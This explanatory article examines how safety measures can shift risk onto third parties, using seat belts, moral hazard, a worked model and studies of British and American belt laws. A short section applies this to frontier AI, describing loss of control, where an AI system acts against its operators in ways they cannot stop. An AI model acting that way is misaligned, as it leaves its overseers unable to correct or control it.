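# How safety measures can shift risk onto third parties, from seat belts and banks to AI development

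## What it means for a safety measure to move risk onto others

A seat belt makes a driver less likely to die in a crash. Because speeding is then less dangerous for her, she may pass a pedestrian at 53 kilometers an hour instead of 50. If she does, she may still be safer than she was without the belt, but the pedestrian, who has no such protection, is in more danger, even though nobody meant him any harm. Something similar can happen when a government backs a bank or a powerful ally backs a state. Whoever is protected has less to lose by taking risks, and some of the resulting harm can fall on people who have no protection.

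The driver in this example is the *protected actor*, the person, firm or state whose expected loss a safety measure reduces. (An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) The pedestrian is a *third party*, someone who can be harmed by the actor's risk-taking, did not choose that risk and is not covered by the actor's protection. On the road, third parties are often *non-occupants*, the road users outside cars, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. The driver's extra speed is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. Under this hypothesis, as Hedlund put it in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The extra danger to the pedestrian is *risk displacement*, a rise in third parties' expected harm caused by a measure that protects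 someone else.

People can respond to a safety measure by taking more risk without moving that risk onto others. A driver who speeds up on an empty road, for example, endangers only herself. But few roads are empty, and as Clemson News explains in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, a driver who uses some of her added safety to save time also raises the risk to other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. How often drivers do this is an empirical question. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview about his 1975 study of American car-safety rules, Peltzman said that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but dispute its size in particular cases.

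### Three routes from protection to harm

A protected driver can endanger others by speeding up, but she can also endanger them without driving any differently, by buying a heavier car. Suppose two cars of 1,500 kilograms each collide head-on at a combined closing speed of 100 kilometers an hour and lock together. Each car's speed changes by 50 kilometers an hour. If one car weighs 3,000 kilograms instead, its change in speed drops to about 33 and the other car's rises to about 67. The two changes always add up to the closing speed, so any reduction for the people in the heavy car is an equal increase for the people in the light one.

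Risk can also move physically from one group to another without a collision. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of a book on the side effects of regulation, Esty gives the example of a well-organized community that campaigns against an incinerator. The incinerator may then end up in a community with less political influence, whose residents breathe the smoke instead.

The remaining route is financial loss-sharing. A government that guarantees a bank's debts changes who pays if the bank's loans go bad, without making the loans any sounder. If the bank takes more risk because someone else will pay part of the loss, this is called *moral hazard*.

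Moral hazard is easy to confuse with risk compensation, since both end with somebody taking more risk. One way to tell them apart is to compare what happens to the loss in a given accident. A seat belt reduces the driver's injuries in a crash, and the driver still bears those that remain. Insurance leaves the damage from a house fire the same but moves the cost to someone else. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple 1985) lists insurance among the arrangements that can misdirect incentives when they ignore such transfers. The distinction matters for policy because charging people a premium that rises with the risk they take can cure moral hazard, since the insurer is then paid for bearing the loss. Such a premium does nothing for a pedestrian the driver hits if the policy covers only the driver's own injuries.

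The harm to him is an *externality*, the economist's word for a cost of someone's decision that falls on people who had no part in it and that the decider does not pay. The law can shrink an externality by making the actor pay for a fraction of the harm to third parties, called the *liability share*. With a share of 40 percent, a driver who considers only her own interest counts 40 cents of every dollar of harm to pedestrians when she chooses her speed.

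Accident counts alone often cannot show whether a safety measure caused harm directly or by changing people's behavior. Whipple describes a study at the University of California at Santa Barbara, where four researchers compared year-to-year trends in bicycle accidents with five engineering steps meant to make cycling safer, including wider bikeways and traffic circles for bicycles. On the whole, the steps seemed to have increased accidents, but the researchers could not say why. Perhaps the traffic circle was itself more hazardous, or perhaps riders used the smoother flow to go faster, which was the explanation the university's engineers apparently preferred. A better design could fix a hazardous circle, but if speed was the problem, it might only encourage riders to go even faster.

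The effect on third parties also depends on the kind of protection the actor receives. A seat belt is a *protective measure*, which reduces the actor's loss when an accident happens. Better brakes are a *preventive measure*, which makes the accident itself less likely for everyone it could hurt. Better brakes make a pedestrian safer at first, and the pedestrian ends up worse off only if the driver responds by taking enough extra risk to outweigh that gain. The driver's seat belt gives the pedestrian no initial gain, so any increase in speed in response to it leaves the pedestrian worse off.

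### When a case counts as displacement

Plenty of safety measures have unpleasant side effects, and most of those are not displacement in the sense used here. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The measure lowers the actor's own expected loss.
2. The actor responds by taking more risk, or the measure itself redirects harm, through physics or through a promise that someone else will pay.
3. Third parties end up worse off than they would have been without the measure.

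Police chases fail this test because they don't make the officer any safer, even though they kill bystanders. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites newspaper figures for 8,074 chases in California in 1994. Of these, 1,983 ended in collisions, and 39 people died, including 12 innocent bystanders. The police accept a danger to one part of the public to protect another, which is a hard trade-off but a different problem from a protected actor taking more risks.

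Flood dams fail this test for a different reason. Whipple recounts Gilbert White's study of natural hazards, which found that a massive American dam-building program had encouraged people to settle on flood plains. The dams stopped most floods, but the rare ones that got past them did more damage than floods had done before the program began. This is risk compensation, but the people harmed were largely those who had moved onto the flood plains. It counts as displacement only to the extent that others were harmed too, such as taxpayers who had to pay for the rebuilding.

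In some cases, it is unclear who counts as a third party. Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani, whose 1981 analysis Whipple reports, examined nine systems for controlling radioactive effluent from nuclear power plants, six of them in use in French reactors. In eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received more radiation than the public was spared, in two cases by a ratio of 400 to 1. Whipple notes that workers and the public face their risks under very different conditions of information, consent and compensation. A technician who knows the dose and is paid for accepting it has at least partly chosen the risk, while one who has been told nothing is much closer to a third party like the pedestrian.

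The hardest part to establish is what would have happened without the measure, since nobody can observe it. Pedestrian deaths may fall because ambulances arrive sooner, even if belted drivers go faster and kill more pedestrians than they would have without belts. Deaths may also rise only because more people own cars. Comparing deaths before and after belts were introduced therefore can't show whether belts moved risk onto pedestrians. That requires an estimate of how many pedestrians would have died without belts, and much of the dispute over car safety is about how to make it.

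Drivers respond to the danger they perceive, so a device that only seems to protect them can lead them to speed up as much as one that works. The driver is then worse off along with the pedestrian. Strictly speaking, this is a failed safety measure and not displacement, because the driver gains nothing, but the pedestrian faces the same added risk in both cases.

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* (the one Esty was reviewing), Graham and Wiener offer a broader classification, based on whether a side effect is the same type of harm as the one the measure targets and whether it falls on the same people. They call it risk transfer when the same type of harm falls on a different population, and risk transformation when both the harm and the population are different. The belted driver who endangers a pedestrian is a case of transfer. Transformation would include one of Wiener's examples, a ban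 on asbestos, which might prevent cancers but cause deaths on the highway because asbestos makes a good lining for brake pads. Displacement can take either form, but it also requires a protected actor whose own expected loss has gone down.

### Lives saved and bystanders hurt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians die in a year without seat belts. If drivers drove as before, seat belts would cut their deaths to 60. But belted drivers go a little faster, which kills 10 more drivers and 5 more pedestrians. Total deaths still fall from 120 to 95, made up of 70 drivers and 25 pedestrians.

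The *offset* is the share of a measure's direct safety gain that riskier behavior cancels. Here the belts directly saved 40 lives, but faster driving led to 15 more deaths, so the offset was 37.5 percent. An offset can be partial, as here, or full, or more than full if the measure causes more deaths than it prevents. These belts saved 25 lives on balance, but they also hurt bystanders. The offset doesn't show that harm because it counts drivers and pedestrians together.

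A real safety measure can save lives overall while badly harming one group, even when no one's behavior changes. Wiener cites a 1997 federal count which found that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children since airbags were introduced in the 1980s. These children were not third parties, because they were passengers, the people the airbags were meant to protect. The total also doesn't show what to do next. Wiener explains that weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, whereas a "smart" airbag might protect both groups better.

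The same care applies to research on driving. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting behavior in American data over time, but concluded that the direct engineering effect of safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. This suggests that the devices improved safety overall, but it doesn't show whether people outside the cars were better or worse off.

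Moving risk onto third parties matters even when total risk falls, partly because the people who bear the added risk may not share the benefit. Many pedestrians also drive, so the protection they get from a seat belt may make up for the added risk they face on foot, but a person who never drives gets only the added risk. The overlap between the two groups can shrink to almost nothing when a measure protects a bank and shifts risk to taxpayers with no money in it, or when the two groups live in different countries. Politics can also leave third parties unprotected. Esty, following Graham and Wiener, observes that regulators easily disregard harms that are spread thinly over many people or fall outside their jurisdiction, which makes the victims an "omitted voice" in the decision. This is a reason to look for displaced risk where nobody has the job of counting it, without assuming that every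 safety measure does hidden damage. Wiener himself thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

### The question about AI labs and states

People have recently applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems do not always do what their developers want. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and an alignment advance is a better method of doing this. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reserves "loss of control scenario"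 for more serious cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

Bengio and colleagues also note that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The difference matters because a system that faithfully does what its developer intends can still harm outsiders, if the developer intends something harmful to them or has not considered them.

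Most leading labs also have a *safety framework*, a published policy stating which safeguards the lab requires at each level of model capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Risk compensation could occur under such a policy because how far a lab will go depends on how safe it judges its systems to be. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older technological disasters, makes the comparison with seat belts directly and warns that safety features can lead operators to take more risks. It adds that people easily mistake better performance for better safety. For example, a system that recognizes objects more reliably makes fewer errors but is also a better tool for surveillance. The seat belt comparison is an analogy, though, and isn't evidence of how labs behave.

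Advances in AI alignment could protect outsiders or shift risk onto them. A serious loss of control could hurt the lab and everyone else, so a method that prevents it would benefit outsiders too, as better brakes do. But a lab that trusts the method may build something much more powerful, and a government that trusts it may put such a system to military use or race a rival to get it first. The rival may try to stop it, and one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It is unclear whether labs and governments that believe alignment has improved will take risks that fall on outsiders, foreign populations and rival states, and whether those people would then be worse off than without the advance.

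## When protecting one party raises the harm to another: a worked model

A seat belt can leave pedestrians worse off. How much worse depends mainly on how strongly the driver responds to the belt and how much of the pedestrians' harm she has to pay for. The small model below separates these two factors. It is an illustration made for this article, and its numbers are not estimates for any real road.

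The idea behind it dates from 1970, when Lave and Weber first suggested that drivers would offset the benefits of safety devices, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006). Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that safety rules had lowered the real cost of an accident and that drivers responded by taking more risk. Robertson (1977) explains in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman thought of drivers as having a "demand for risk" tied to their "driving intensity". That intensity depends on how much they want to earn and what they expect a crash to cost them.

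### The price of driving faster

In the model, the driver chooses an intensity, x, which covers everything she does to get more out of driving at the price of more danger, such as speeding or leaving less room. Accidents happen at a rate of p times x, so driving twice as intensely causes twice as many. Without a belt, each accident costs the driver L and other people H. The belt removes a fraction s of the driver's loss, which leaves her with (1 − s)L, and does nothing about H. She also has to pay a fraction λ of H, her liability share. Her expected cost for each unit of intensity is therefore:

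c = p[(1 − s)L + λH]

When this cost falls, she drives more intensely. In the model, x is proportional to c^(−ε), where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly her behavior responds. If ε is 0, she drives as before. If it is 0.2, a 1 percent fall in the cost raises her intensity by about 0.2 percent. If it is 1, halving the cost doubles her intensity.

Suppose an accident does as much harm to others as to an unbelted driver (H = L), the belt cuts the driver's loss by 45 percent (s = 0.45), ε is 0.2, and she pays nothing for the harm to others (λ = 0). The belt then cuts her cost to 0.55 of what it was, and her intensity rises by a factor of 0.55^(−0.2), or about 1.13. Accidents rise by 13 percent, and so does the harm to others, since each accident hurts them as much as before. The driver's own harm falls by 38 percent, to 0.55 × 1.13, or 0.62 of its old level. Total harm falls by about 13 percent.

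The size of the offset in this example depends on whose injuries we count. If she had driven as before, the belt would have cut her harm by 45 percent. Her faster driving cancels about 16 percent of that gain if we count only harm to her, and about 44 percent if we also count harm to pedestrians. A researcher who looked only at drivers would correctly conclude that belts work well for drivers, but would miss most of the offset.

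The belt does not always reduce total harm. With λ at 0, it stops reducing total harm once ε reaches about 0.43, even though the driver is still much safer than she was without it. With ε still at 0.2, the belt increases total harm if an accident does more than about three times as much harm to others as to the unbelted driver. A modest response is therefore more worrying in activities where others suffer most of the harm.

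Suppose the driver has to pay for all the harm she does to others (λ = 1). An accident cost her 2L before the belt and costs her 1.55L with it. Because her cost falls by only 22.5 percent, her intensity, and with it the harm to others, rises by about 5 percent instead of 13. It still rises because the belt lowers the total cost of an accident, even when that total includes everyone's injuries. Full liability would also have made her drive about 13 percent less intensely before the belt. If belts and full liability arrived together, others would suffer about 8 percent less harm than they did before either. In practice, the share a driver pays depends on liability law, her insurance and whether she has the money.

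### Better brakes instead of belts

Suppose instead that engineers improve the brakes, which cuts p, the accident rate per unit of intensity, by 45 percent. The driver's cost again falls by 45 percent, whatever her liability share, and she again drives 13 percent more intensely. But the lower accident rate outweighs the extra intensity, so accidents fall by 38 percent, and the harm to the driver and to others falls with them.

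The table compares these cases with one in which the belted driver doesn't change her behavior. The driver's harm covers only her own injuries, not what she pays to others.

| Measure | Driving intensity | Driver's harm | Others' harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt, no change in behavior | 0% | −45% | 0% | −22.5% |
| Belt, driver pays none of others' harm | +13% | −38% | +13% | −13% |
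| Belt, driver pays all of others' harm | +5% | −42% | +5% | −18% |
| Brakes, any liability share | +13% | −38% | −38% | −38% |

A driver who pays nothing for others' injuries benefits exactly as much from the brakes as from the belt, and judging by her own injuries, she would call them equally safe. But the brakes reduce the harm to pedestrians by 38 percent, while the belt raises it by 13 percent. Calling a device "safe" therefore does little to predict its effect on third parties. It is more useful to ask whether the device is preventive, like the brakes, or only protective, like the belt. In this model, a preventive measure leaves others worse off only if ε is above 1.

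Economists have drawn a similar distinction since Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-insurance means spending money to make a loss smaller, and self-protection means spending it to make the loss less likely. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, uses "prevention" for both, a broader sense than "preventive" has here.

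Ehrlich and Becker showed that ordinary insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, while ordinary insurance and self-protection could be complements, as Courbage (2001) summarizes in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. A homeowner with a generous fire policy has less reason to buy a sprinkler, because both reduce what a fire would cost her. But if her insurer charges less for a house with sound wiring, the policy may give her another reason to rewire.

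Their terms describe what happens to the person who takes the measure, so a measure can count as self-protection without preventing harm to third parties. A burglar alarm makes a break-in less likely for its owner, but if the burglar goes next door instead, the alarm has only moved the crime. Brakes are different because the accident the driver avoids doesn't happen to someone else instead.

The comparison in the table assumes that drivers respond equally strongly to belts and brakes, and they may not. In Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans argues that drivers respond much more to changes in the chance of a crash than to changes in how badly one would hurt them. They can feel better brakes every time they stop, while death is too improbable and abstract to affect their everyday driving. He thinks the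 prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the danger of being killed. If ε were 0.6 for brakes and 0.05 for belts, both effects would be smaller than in the table, but brakes would still cut others' harm by 21 percent and belts would still raise it by 3 percent.

Racing drivers may be an exception. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found a larger response when it looked specifically at changes in the chance of dying in a given accident, the opposite of what Evans would expect. But racing is a poor guide to ordinary driving. By Evans's count, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate for the same distance.

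### Whether people use up all of the protection

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the boldest prediction about the size of the response. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the "target level of risk" in the population, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in exchange for the benefits of risky behavior.

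The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. Drivers weigh the risk they perceive against the risk they accept, and become bolder or more careful until the two match. A new safety device is like a warm day, which changes how hard the heating has to work but has no lasting effect on the temperature of the house. Only resetting the thermostat, which means changing the risk drivers accept, has a lasting effect. One way to do this is to reward people for driving without accidents.

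For a driver who pays nothing for the harm she does to others, this is the case where ε equals 1. With the same belt, she drives 82 percent more intensely and her own expected harm returns to its old level, but the harm to others rises by 82 percent and total harm by 41 percent. These increases assume that other people don't change their behavior. In Wilde's theory they would, because pedestrians also have a target level of risk and would become more careful as traffic got worse.

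Evans thinks the theory is plainly false. In American figures he cites, deaths per kilometer were over 800 percent higher on one class of rural road than on urban Interstates. Wilde's target applies to each hour on the road, so a faster road should have fewer deaths per kilometer, but the theory could explain a gap that large only if traffic on the Interstates moved more than nine times as fast. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, also reject Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated his theory.

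The theory's defenders reply that deaths per kilometer are the wrong measure. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that this rate fell greatly over the twentieth century, but that accidents per head of population showed no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment. People may have traveled more because roads were safer, or they may have become richer and bought cars, which has little to do with a target level of risk.

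Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that the evidence conflicts because people sometimes can't cancel a change in risk, even if they want to. In their simulation, drivers could cancel it, and some specific behaviors more than made up for the change. That supports the idea that people respond strongly to changes in risk, but it doesn't establish that each person holds total risk constant. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, finds the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk. That seems right to me about the strictest version, and it is a serious defect because an unmeasurable target can be made to fit any accident rate.

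Economists usually see no reason for the response to settle at exactly this point. Evans describes a 1977 model in which a "rational" driver weighs the time she saves by speeding against the harm she expects from a crash. When her car becomes safer, she uses part of the improvement to drive faster and keeps the rest as safety, so the offset is partial. An experiment he ran with a colleague on private roads fits this pattern. Better acceleration added half a second to drivers' safety margin when they pulled across in front of an oncoming car, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps.

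How much extra risk people take when they are better protected depends on what they gain by taking it. A commuter stuck behind a truck can't go faster because she is wearing a seat belt, so she gets almost nothing from it except safety. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, and the Formula One study estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

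The offset can also exceed the safety gain, because a safer activity attracts more people. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers who care only about their health smoke twice as many, which leaves each smoker's risk unchanged. But fewer of them quit and more non-smokers start, so deaths from smoking rise. A safety device might instead make people more careful. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that she could crash.

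He is also skeptical of the economists' model because it assumes that drivers are always trying to save time. He cites a survey in Kuwait one August which found that 30 percent of car occupants were just driving around in their air-conditioned cars to keep cool. The model here doesn't assume that drivers calculate anything, but it does assume that they respond to danger in a fairly regular way. Without evidence from the specific activity, ε could be almost anything.

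### When the protection looks better than it is

A driver may also overrate a belt that works. Suppose it still cuts her loss by 45 percent, but she believes the cut is 70 percent. She then drives 27 percent more intensely, instead of the 13 percent she would choose if she knew the truth, and the harm to others rises by 27 percent. Her own harm falls by 30 percent instead of 38, so she is still safer than she was without a belt. Correcting her mistake would help both her and the pedestrians, which is not true of most ways to make her slow down.

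If the device does nothing and she believes in the 45 percent, everyone's harm rises by 13 percent. Painted crosswalks may be a real example of false security, with pedestrians as the ones who trusted the device. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks, in which drivers hit 177 pedestrians in the marked ones and 31 in the unmarked ones. The rate was about twice as high in the marked crosswalks, even after allowing for their heavier use. Evans infers that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful to match. The accident counts fit that explanation but can't show what the pedestrians were thinking.

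A driver who makes the opposite mistake, and doesn't know that her car has become safer, drives as before. She gets the full 45 percent benefit and adds nothing to anyone else's risk. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example of shatterproof windscreens, which, unlike better brakes, don't tempt people to drive faster. Evans knows of no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see.

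General overconfidence has a different effect from overrating a particular device. A driver who always thinks crashes are half as likely as they are will drive about 15 percent more intensely than she should, with or without a belt. But the belt still cuts the harm she expects from a crash by 45 percent, so wearing it makes her drive 13 percent more intensely, the same increase as for anyone else. Predicting how a safety measure will change behavior requires knowing how much safer people think it has made them, which may have little to do with how safe they felt before.

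### Learning, caution and concern for others

The driver in the model responds immediately, but real people have to discover that their risk has changed. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents fell sharply at first. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, they returned to their earlier trend once road users found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. A study of only the first few months would have recorded a large but temporary improvement. With a new safety device, people may instead respond too little at first, because they can take months to trust it and start taking more risks. Learning is slowest where accidents are rare, since a driver can overrate her protection for decades without having a crash that reveals the mistake.

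The pedestrians in the model don't change their behavior, either. In reality, they may wait longer to cross a faster road, or stop walking along it. If they crossed about 11 percent less often, the number of injuries would return to its level before seat belts, even though each crossing was more dangerous and they had given up trips they wanted to make. A street can have few accidents because people are afraid of it, which is a reason to take seriously Adams's complaint that accident statistics are a worthless measure of danger. "Worthless" is too strong, though, because injuries are a large part of the harm. Adams wants road-safety experts to worry less about protecting people from themselves and more about distributing the risk fairly.

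In the model, the driver is also indifferent to anyone she doesn't have to pay, but most real drivers would hate to hit a pedestrian. If she counts a stranger's injury as half as bad as her own, she behaves as though her liability share were 50 percent, and the belt raises the harm to others by about 7 percent instead of 13. People who care about the victim may still take less care when there is a safety device. Winston and colleagues mention evidence that parents take fewer precautions to keep children away from cigarette lighters that have a safety device, and pay less attention to infants in bath seats designed to prevent drowning. These parents presumably care about their children at least as much as about themselves, but they may still leave the room if they trust the bath seat.

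## Seat belts, heavier cars and the people outside them

A driver's seat belt can affect a pedestrian only by changing how the driver behaves, so deaths among people outside vehicles are the natural place to look for displaced risk. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of American belt laws, uses these deaths as its main test.

If deaths outside cars rise after a belt law and nothing else has changed, drivers have probably become less careful. But other things usually have changed. For example, fewer people may be walking or cycling, and Cohen and Einav could find no figures on this for individual states. A rise is also hard to detect because the numbers are small. Between 1983 and 1997, the years Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 Americans a year died inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them. A few hundred extra deaths outside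 vehicles would matter a great deal, but they could easily look like ordinary variation from year to year.

### Peltzman and his early critics

Peltzman's 1975 study compared trends in American road deaths before and after the federal safety rules of 1968, relating published death counts to economic and other variables. He concluded that the rules had reduced deaths inside cars, but that extra deaths outside them had canceled the gain. This is the most extreme form of displacement short of a net loss of life, because drivers keep their benefit and other people bear all of the harm.

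A single national change is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because anything else that altered the trend at about the same time could look like an effect of the rules. Seat belts also can't have had much effect in those years, because few people wore them, though the 1968 rules required manufacturers to install them. Even in 1985, only 19 percent of Americans wore them, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026) in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. If Peltzman's drivers were taking more risk because they felt protected, most of that feeling must have come from other parts of the car.

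Robertson replied in 1977 with *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. He rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed that the standards reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham later studied American trends and found some offset but a much larger direct gain, a result closer to Robertson's position.

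The economist Christopher Garbacz then published several results that were awkward for both sides. In some, higher belt use was associated with more deaths inside cars as well as outside. It's hard to see how belts could increase deaths inside cars, since even a driver who offsets all of her added protection by driving less carefully only returns to her old level of risk.

Cohen and Einav's convincing explanation is that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When they compared states without allowing for lasting differences between them, 10 percent higher belt use went with about 1.6 percent more deaths outside cars. Once they allowed for those differences, it went with about 1.2 percent fewer such deaths. The first comparison mostly reflected differences between safe and dangerous states.

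### Britain's experiment in 1983

On January 31, 1983, Britain began requiring drivers and front-seat passengers of cars and light vans to wear seat belts, for a three-year trial. According to the official report, quoted in Blakemore's trade magazine article *Trial Goes Full Circle*, belt use rose from around 50 percent to 97 percent on motorways, and from 25–30 percent to 90 percent on built-up and minor roads. Britain should be a good place to find displaced risk, because most pedestrians are on built-up roads and more than half of the drivers there started wearing belts almost at once.

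The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent analysis. In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986), they applied a structural time-series model to monthly casualty figures. Such a model breaks a series into components such as trend and seasonal pattern. This let them estimate how much casualties after the law differed from what those patterns would have produced without it.

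As Blakemore reports, they found that the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23 percent, and the number of light-van drivers by 20 percent. The number fell by 0.5 percent among pedestrians and rose by 5 percent among cyclists, but neither of these two changes was statistically significant, which means ordinary variation could have produced them.

Their figures also cover rear-seat passengers. The 1983 law did not require these passengers to wear belts, but they rode with drivers who had just started wearing theirs. If those drivers had become much more reckless, their rear-seat passengers should have been among the first to be hurt. Deaths and serious injuries in the back rose by 3 percent, which was also insignificant. This is some evidence against a large change in driving, unless passengers were moving between the front and the back to avoid the law.

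Other figures are harder to interpret. The official report says that casualties in buses, coaches and heavy goods vehicles increased significantly after January 1983, and that this "cannot readily be linked" to belts. That may be right, but the law did not protect these people either, so dismissing the increase is risky when the question is whether outsiders suffered. An early paper, *Legislation for Seat Belt Use In Britain* (1984), also found increases among pedestrians, motorcyclists and rear-seat passengers in the law's first five months, and attributed them partly to the season.

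The government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory studied the law's first full year in *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* (Scott and Willis, 1985). Scott and Willis used monthly figures going back to 1979 and allowed for trends, seasons and possible links with traffic volume. They estimated that the law had prevented about 7,000 deaths and serious injuries in the front seats of cars and vans, including around 500 deaths. They also checked whether drivers were hitting more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and had "so far" found no convincing evidence that they were.

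#### The dispute over deaths

John Adams, the geographer who led the opposition to the law, bases much of his case on deaths alone. Combined figures for deaths and serious injuries can hide a rise in deaths because they mainly reflect injuries. In Scott and Willis's estimate, deaths made up only about one in 14 of the casualties the law prevented. If belted drivers hit about as many pedestrians as before but at higher speeds, more of those pedestrians would die, and the combined total might barely change.

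In the blog post *Seat belts*, Adams compares the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed in Britain with the number of car occupants killed. This ratio fell from 0.96 in 1970 to 0.81 in 1982, then jumped to 1.00 in 1983 and did not drop below 0.81 until 1989. Adams takes the jump as a sign that the seat belt law has caused deaths among vulnerable road users every year since.

The ratio cannot show that, because it also rises when belts save people inside cars. If car-occupant deaths fell by 19 percent and deaths outside cars didn't change, the ratio would go from 0.81 to 1.00. The actual fall may have been close to 19 percent. In the 20 months after the law, driver deaths were 18 percent lower and front-seat passenger deaths 20 percent lower than in the corresponding 20 months before it, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. Including back-seat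 deaths would make the overall fall somewhat smaller, so some increase in deaths outside cars is possible. But most of the jump that alarms Adams probably came from the law reducing deaths inside cars.

Better evidence for Adams comes from supporters of the seat belt law, who had no reason to exaggerate its harm. In 2008, Richard Allsop and several colleagues defended the law in the statistics magazine *Significance*. As Adams quotes them, they estimated that it had saved a net 164 lives in its first year, and that the reduction in deaths inside cars was "appreciably offset by extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists." In his reply, *Seat Belts*, Adams (2008) took a little consolation that his opponents had stopped denying that risk compensation exists.

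When Parliament considered whether to keep the law, the government had made a similar claim, that the law saved at least 200 lives a year after allowing for changes in deaths among pedestrians and rear-seat passengers, according to Hansard's *Seat belts*. That is less than half of Scott and Willis's estimate of 500 front-seat deaths prevented. The difference is not an estimate of how many people the law killed, because the two figures come from different methods and the government offered 200 as a minimum.

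Allsop and colleagues argue that banning every safety measure that shifts some deaths from one group to another would rule out many good ones. Adams responds by imagining a lottery that kills healthy people chosen at random and gives their organs to patients who need them. One person's heart and liver could save two lives, so the lottery would also save more people than it kills. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the lottery kills people deliberately and a belt law doesn't. But Adams is right that a net saving of 164 lives does not settle whether it was acceptable to put pedestrians in more danger, particularly if nobody did anything to make them safer in return.

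#### Drink-driving and the Isles report

Britain also introduced evidential breath testing in 1983, the same year as its seat belt law, which made it easier to prosecute drunk drivers. Adams cites government figures showing that nearly all of the fall in driver deaths that year was among drivers who had been drinking. He asks why belts would have saved these drivers and almost no others.

Drink-driving can't explain the whole pattern, because keeping drunk drivers off the road would protect rear-seat passengers as well as people in the front. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 23 percent among drivers but did not fall among rear-seat passengers, as one would expect from a law about front-seat belts.

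The breath tests also make the pedestrian figures less reassuring. Fewer drunk drivers should have meant fewer injured pedestrians, so the almost unchanged number of pedestrian casualties could hide an increase caused by belted drivers. Nobody can work out the size of any such increase from national totals, because both laws took effect in the same year.

Early comparisons between countries were crude. *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982) surveyed countries that together had over 80 percent of the world's cars. Road deaths fell substantially in most of them after the 1973 oil crisis, and they fell further in countries without belt laws than in those with them. But countries without belt laws may have cut their driving more when fuel became expensive, or differed in other ways that affected deaths.

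Before the British vote, the Department of Transport commissioned J. E. Isles to review an earlier version of this work. Adams says in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that Isles examined eight European countries with belt laws and found no "detectable change in road death rates." The report was ready in April 1981, three months before the main parliamentary debate, but the department did not publish it, and the public did not learn of it until *New Scientist* revealed it in 1985.

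The department should have given Parliament the report, but the report's finding is weaker than Adams suggests. A real reduction of a few percent could easily go unnoticed in the annual totals of eight countries, and an unchanged total doesn't show who died. Belts may have done very little, or they may have saved drivers while causing an equal number of pedestrian deaths.

### American states that changed their laws at different times

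The United States offers a better comparison, because its states adopted belt laws in different years. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state but New Hampshire had followed. Researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that haven't, which removes the effects of nationwide changes such as safer cars or a recession. Comparing each state with its own past removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as bad weather or dangerous roads.

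The laws also differed in strength. Primary laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws let them fine her only if they have stopped her for something else. Cohen and Einav estimated that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11. If belts make drivers more dangerous to others, primary laws should do more harm to pedestrians.

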